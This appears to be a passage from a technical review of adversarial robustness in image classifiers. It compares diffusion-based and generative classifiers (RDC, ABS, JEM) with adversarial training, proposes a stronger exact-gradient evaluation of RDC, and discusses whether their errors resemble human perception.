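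### Adversarial training has moved on

While these questions about RDC stayed open, adversarial training improved, largely with the help of diffusion models. Huang and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on adversarial images and also reward it for producing features similar to those that a fixed diffusion model computes for the unaltered image:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\text{sim}\big(g(h(x')),\, d(x_t)\big).$$

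Here $h(x')$ denotes the classifier's features of the attacked image, $d(x_t)$ the diffusion model's features of the original image with a little noise added, and $g$ a small network that translates between them. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two, and $\lambda$ is 1.2.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. All the networks were trained against L-infinity changes, so the L2 column tests them on a kind of change they were not trained for.

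| Network and generated training images | Diffusion features | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | No | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-34-10, none | Yes | 89.18% | 57.71% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | No | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | Yes | 93.17% | 67.86% | 71.77% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million | No | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% |
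| Vision transformer, 50 million | Yes | 95.13% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

The generated images seem to help much more than the features, although the networks and training lengths also differ. The features add half a point to two and a half points of robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, they raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%.

A control experiment shows that the benefit comes from learning to denoise. Huang's team trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them, then used its features in the same way. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% with the real diffusion features to 62.62%, which is below the 63.35% reached with neither set of features. In a similar control, Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion network directly to classify and found that it had no robustness. Both results support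 the idea that denoising teaches a network features that are harder to attack, whether or not RDC itself is robust.

RDC's 75.67% is still 3.6 points above the best L-infinity figure in the table. The margin of error for 512 images is 3.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The slower version of RDC leads by eight points, which is too much for chance, but that lead was measured with the same shortcut in the attack. Under L2 changes, RDC's 82.03% clearly beats the transformer's 73.68%, but an older network trained against L2 changes reached 84.77%.

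On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues reported a larger lead for RDC, 53.12% against 42.67%. RDC's figure comes from 128 images and has a margin of error of almost nine points. The other figure cannot come from 128 images, because 54 correct would be 42.19% and 55 would be 42.97%. It probably comes from a larger test, which would mean the two classifiers were not tested on the same set of images.

A defender choosing today has better evidence for adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks use no randomness and run no search at test time, so a standard attack can use their exact gradients. They are also far faster than RDC, which takes 1.43 seconds per image.

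### A test that would settle it

The most important missing experiment is an attack on RDC with exact gradients through all five search steps. Chen and colleagues stopped at one step because second derivatives took too much memory. An attacker should be able to avoid this problem by storing the state of the search before each step, then applying $J_5^\top$, $J_4^\top$ and so on in turn, recomputing whatever each step needs. Five steps would then need little more memory than one. The classifier's score is a sum over noise levels, so the attacker can also compute its gradient one level at a time and add up the results. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* develops exact-gradient attacks of this kind for purification defenses and tests each adversarial image repeatedly.

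The attack should try to raise the denoising error of the right label relative to each of the nine wrong labels in turn. It should average gradients over fresh noise samples, restart from several points and include a method that uses only predicted labels. If the attack works, accuracy should fall to zero as the permitted change to the image grows.

The computation is large, but a well-equipped laboratory could run it. If one gradient takes three times as long as one classification, attacking 1,000 images with 200 steps and ten noise draws per step would take about 100 days on one graphics card, or one day on 100 cards. A pilot with one draw per step would take a tenth of the time.

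Evaluators should also run the same attack with a fixed random seed. If accuracy dropped sharply only when the attacker knew the seed, RDC's protection would depend on fresh noise. That is legitimate if the defender draws new noise for every image, but an attacker who is allowed to submit an image many times could weaken that protection.

The plain diffusion classifier and a recent adversarially trained network should be tested on the same 1,000 images. If RDC stayed clearly ahead of the adversarially trained network under exact gradients, its robustness would be real by the usual standard. If its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell to about 36%, the level of the plain classifier, the preliminary step would have been making adversarial examples harder to find, not removing them. A result in between would mean the step helps but the published figure is too high.

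## Do images that fool generative classifiers also look ambiguous to people?

Advocates of generative classifiers claim high robust accuracy and also expect the remaining errors to make sense to people. If a classifier labels an image a 9 because it resembles other 9s, an attacker who wants to turn a 7 into a 9 has to make it look like a 9, so people should also be unsure which digit it is.

### What the designers of ABS saw

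Schott and colleagues' standard for solving MNIST included a requirement that a classifier's errors make sense to people. To support their claim that ABS makes such errors, they displayed, for one random digit from each class, the smallest L2 change that any of their attacks had found to fool each classifier. The changes that fooled an ordinary network were almost invisible. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network were easy to see but made little sense as digits. Those that fooled ABS often made the image look partway between two digits.

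The researchers judged by eye whether the images that fooled the classifier looked ambiguous. A fairer test would mix these images with digits altered by the same L2 distance in random directions, and ask people who don't know which is which to name each digit.

The way ABS works gives some reason to believe that images that fool it also look ambiguous to people. The most efficient small L2 change moves the image in the direction of the rival decoder's picture minus the correct decoder's. It adds ink where only the rival digit has ink and removes ink where only the correct digit has it. A stronger attack would make this change fainter but not less meaningful, as long as both decoders produce recognizable digits. If the decoder for 3s can also produce a 5, the two pictures may differ only in details that mean nothing to people.

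A weak attack can also make errors look more meaningful than they are. Latent Descent blends the rival picture into the image, so its results resemble a mixture of two digits by construction. Any attack that misses the smallest changes that would fool the classifier produces larger, more visible ones. Meaningful errors also don't require a learned model of each class. Schott and colleagues note that some adversarial images for the nearest-neighbour classifier also fall between two digits, almost by design.

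The researchers also started with random noise and changed it until a classifier gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. The ordinary network and the adversarially trained one reached this confidence on unrecognizable images. The researchers report that ABS does not give such confident answers far from the training data.

The offset in its modified softmax contributes to this result, because it pulls every class's probability towards 10% when all ten fits are poor. It is not enough on its own, since adding it to ordinary networks did not help. The offset also makes the search harder, because the ten scores on pure noise are tiny compared with it, and small changes to the image barely affect the probabilities that guide the search. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no noise image would be classified confidently.

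### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, tested people instead of judging the images by eye. Accurate classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary digits, so those digits cannot show which classifier's answers are closer to people's. The team therefore generated images on which two classifiers disagree. At least one classifier must be wrong about each image, and people's answers show which.

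Suppose that classifier A should see class $a$ and classifier B should see class $b$. The search maximizes a smoothed version of

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a|x),\; 1-p_A(b|x),\; p_B(b|x),\; 1-p_B(a|x)\,\}.$$

If A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 30% to a 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is the lowest of these, 0.7, just short of the 0.75 the team wanted. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the team let each classifier report several digits or none.

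Each search started from random noise, which guards against gradient masking. If a classifier's gradients are useless, the search cannot turn noise into an image that the classifier labels confidently, so the failure is obvious and is not mistaken for robustness. For the digit classifiers, including ABS, the team estimated the gradients numerically.

They compared nine classifiers on MNIST. Six were discriminative:

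- an ordinary convolutional network, and a copy that also trained on images without digits
- two networks with more unusual designs, a capsule network and a predictive coding network
- two adversarially trained networks, one for L-infinity changes and one for L2 changes

The other three were a version of the capsule network that picks the digit it reconstructs best, a kernel density estimator that computes each class's likelihood from the pixel distances between the image and the training digits, and ABS.

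The team combined 720 synthesized images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs, with 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated the probability that each digit was present in each image. The team then correlated each person's ratings with each classifier's probabilities.

ABS predicted the ratings best, followed by the density estimator, the reconstructing capsule network and the network adversarially trained against L2 changes. The other five did significantly worse. When ABS was paired with a discriminative network, people nearly always saw the digit that ABS assigned to the image. In pairs of discriminative networks, both assigned high confidence to images that mostly looked meaningless to people, even if one of the networks had been trained on images without digits.

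Three further checks supported the result. Splitting the ordinary network into ten networks, one per digit, did not make it more human-like, so having a separate model for each digit does not explain ABS's advantage. Features from a network trained on photographs did not help either. ABS also kept its advantage when the searches started from real digits.

The test favoured ABS in one respect, because 300 of the 720 images came from the 15 pairs, out of 36, that consisted of two discriminative networks. A classifier can do well on most of those images just by labelling them as containing no digit. Part of ABS's lead may reflect the same low confidence on noise that Schott and colleagues had described.

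The density estimator came second even though it learns no features, which also suggests that comparing pixels explains much of the agreement with people on MNIST. On the 100 ordinary digits, both the density estimator and ABS predicted people's ratings less well than the discriminative networks did. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

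For CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues used JEM, the hybrid classifier, because ABS doesn't work well on photographs. JEM took 20 sampling steps from each image before classifying it. They compared it with six other classifiers, using two batches of 420 synthesized images, with 30 people rating each batch, plus 60 ordinary photographs. JEM predicted people's ratings best overall, ahead of two adversarially trained networks. The density estimator, which had come second on digits, came last.

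JEM also beat an ordinary network of the same design, which is good evidence that generative training and the sampling steps make a classifier more human-like. Its lead over adversarially trained networks is less convincing because it was not significant on the synthesized images alone. JEM beat those networks on ordinary photographs, but a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet did best there.

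*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) later applied the method to faces. People judged how different the two faces in each pair looked, and the researchers tested how well six neural networks matched these judgments. The best match on the synthesized faces, and again on a second set, was a network that had learned to recover the parameters a graphics model had used to draw each face. This supports the idea that people perceive the causes of an image, but the network recovers those causes without generating an image to check its estimates.

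### When the digit changes and the label does not

A classifier can also fail by giving an image the same label after its true class has changed. In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues called this failure excessive invariance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* considered only cases where the change to the image is small, and tested ABS.

The researchers altered 100 random MNIST digits without using any classifier. For each digit, a program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find the one that matched most closely. For the L0 test, it sorted the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters needed to make a convincing new digit. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, mainly requires erasing the strokes that close its loops. For the L-infinity test, it moved every pixel's value towards that of the matching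 image by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. This happened for 55 of the 100 images in the L0 test, and for 21 and 37 in the two L-infinity tests. The table shows how often each classifier gave these images the same new label that people did.

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
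| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Both versions of ABS agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Some of these figures come from very few images (the 14% for ABS is three out of 21). The L0 result is firmer, with ABS agreeing with people on 32 of 55 images and the undefended network on 44. A disagreement doesn't always mean the classifier kept the old label, since it may have chosen a third digit.

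Rounding probably explains the results for Binary ABS under L-infinity. People can see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, but Binary ABS rounds it to black. The classifier therefore receives almost the original digit, so the stroke has little effect on its class models.

That explanation does not apply to plain ABS, which is too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others of the same size. At a distance of 0.3, attacks meant to leave the digit unchanged fool it on 92% of images, yet it misses most of the changes that people notice.

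People's labels also limit how robust a classifier should be. If people relabel half of all digits after changes of some size, a classifier that always agrees with them cannot have a median L0 distance above that size. The median of 25 changed pixels isn't directly comparable with Binary ABS's median L0 distance of 36, because it covers only the 55 digits that the program managed to change. But those were 55% of all the digits, and changing them took an average of 25.9 pixels. The limit may therefore well be close to 36, in which case a much higher median for Binary ABS would be a fault.

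Robust accuracy counts only the original label as correct, even if the altered image now shows a different digit. Changing at most 25 pixels turned at least 28 of the 100 digits into a different digit, so a classifier that agreed with people on all of these would score at most 72% at that distance. Binary ABS scored 63% and ABS 43%, both below that limit.

The paper argues that no single limit on pixel changes can stop a classifier both from missing changes that alter what an image shows and from being fooled by changes that don't. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Scattering 40 specks over the same 3 could leave it a 3. A classifier that keeps its label for every change of up to 40 pixels still calls the 5 a 3, while one that is robust only up to 19 pixels may be fooled by the specks. The researchers prove that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard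 as solving the classification problem. This matters for ABS because its class models compare images by pixel distance.

Mathematical guarantees don't solve the problem either, since they also assume that the true class stays the same. One discriminative network was proven to be 87% accurate under all L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them.

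### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

For photographs, most of the evidence on human-like errors comes from images distorted without an attacker. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, into classifiers. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, they chose the label that gave the smallest denoising error. Parti generates an image piece by piece and gives the image's likelihood directly. The prompt for each class was "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name.

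They used 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise, and compared the classifiers' answers with 85,120 judgments that 90 people had made. One set combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias averages 96%.

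*Error consistency* measures whether two observers get the same images wrong. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they match on 78%, $\kappa$ is 0.10/0.32, or 0.31.

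| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

All three generative classifiers had a higher shape bias than any discriminative network tested. Imagen also had the highest error consistency, but the other two did no better on that measure than CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

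The last row suggests that noise causes much of the shape bias. Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to an ordinary ResNet-50's images, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 78% without any generative model. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides outlines. The network also became less accurate, and its errors became less like people's, so a high shape bias does not mean a classifier sees as people do.

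Shape bias also excludes answers that match neither cue. The test has 1,200 images, so a classifier could choose the shape for 99, the texture for one and neither for the other 1,100, and still score 99%.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues, including Wieland Brendel, one of the designers of ABS, challenged the claim about Imagen in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). They point out that Imagen received images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking the images in the same way for OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, raised its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring them raised it to 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31. More blur also steadily increased OpenCLIP's shape bias.

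Shrinking cannot explain the shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received images of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels. But their errors were no more human-like than CLIP's, so the main evidence that generative classifiers make human-like mistakes on photographs was Imagen's error consistency. A discriminative network can exceed that consistency with a simple blur.

The human data are also a poor test of analysis by synthesis. Wolff and colleagues explain that people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to suppress recurrent processing in the visual cortex. If the brain checks its guesses by feedback, this procedure interrupts the checking. Wolff and colleagues also found that human vision works roughly like a blur filter at such short durations.

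Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, set out to isolate the training objective. They trained 11 versions of JEM with the same architecture and data, each maximizing

$$\alpha\, r\,\log p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\log p(y|x),$$

where $r$ keeps the two terms at a comparable strength. The versions ranged from purely discriminative ($\alpha = 0$) to purely generative ($\alpha = 1$). The team compared them with people on six tasks, including shape bias, error consistency, judgments of gloss and the image regions that people find informative. An intermediate version was the most human-like on every task, often one near $\alpha = 0.5$.

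The team conclude that human-like vision needs a balance of both objectives. This isn't evidence against generative classifiers, because the $\alpha = 1$ version never uses the labels in training and so isn't a generative classifier. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula is the usual training objective of a generative classifier, apart from the factor $r$ and an overall scale, and the best versions were often close to this setting.

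*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with an OpenCLIP model that used the same text encoder. The diffusion classifiers were better at matching attributes to the right objects, but they relied more on the background and on shortcuts related to the size and order of objects. An attacker could try to exploit their reliance on the background, and the images that fooled them would not look ambiguous to people.

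### Do human-like errors predict resistance to attack?

The results for JEM are evidence against a close link between predicting people's judgments and resisting attacks. JEM predicted people's judgments of the synthesized CIFAR-10 images about as well as the adversarially trained networks did. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, it was far less robust to L-infinity attacks than an adversarially trained network. The comparison is rough because the two teams tested different adversarially trained networks, and JEM's robustness depends on how many sampling steps it uses.

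The MNIST results show a similar mismatch. The network trained against L-infinity changes withstood them far better than ABS did, but it was among the worst predictors of people's judgments, while ABS was the best. Robustness and the ability to predict people's judgments agree better under L2. ABS was the most robust classifier in its designers' L2 tests, and the network trained against L2 changes predicted people's judgments better than the one trained against L-infinity changes. These are too few classifiers to establish a general rule.

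Human-like shape bias and error consistency give little reason to expect robustness to attack, because they measure behaviour on a fixed set of images, while an attacker can search near each image for one that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier could make the same mistakes as people on all 17 of Jaini's image sets and still have an adversarial example close to each image. Blurring, for example, gave OpenCLIP the highest error consistency, but an attacker can compute gradients through a blur and concentrate the change in the coarse detail that survives it.

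Synthesized images are a harder test because they come from a search for images on which a classifier's confidence is unjustified. However, the search starts from noise rather than a real photograph, so it can miss small changes to photographs that would fool the classifier. Human-like answers on synthesized images are good evidence about what a classifier has learned, but they cannot replace testing with an attack designed for that classifier.
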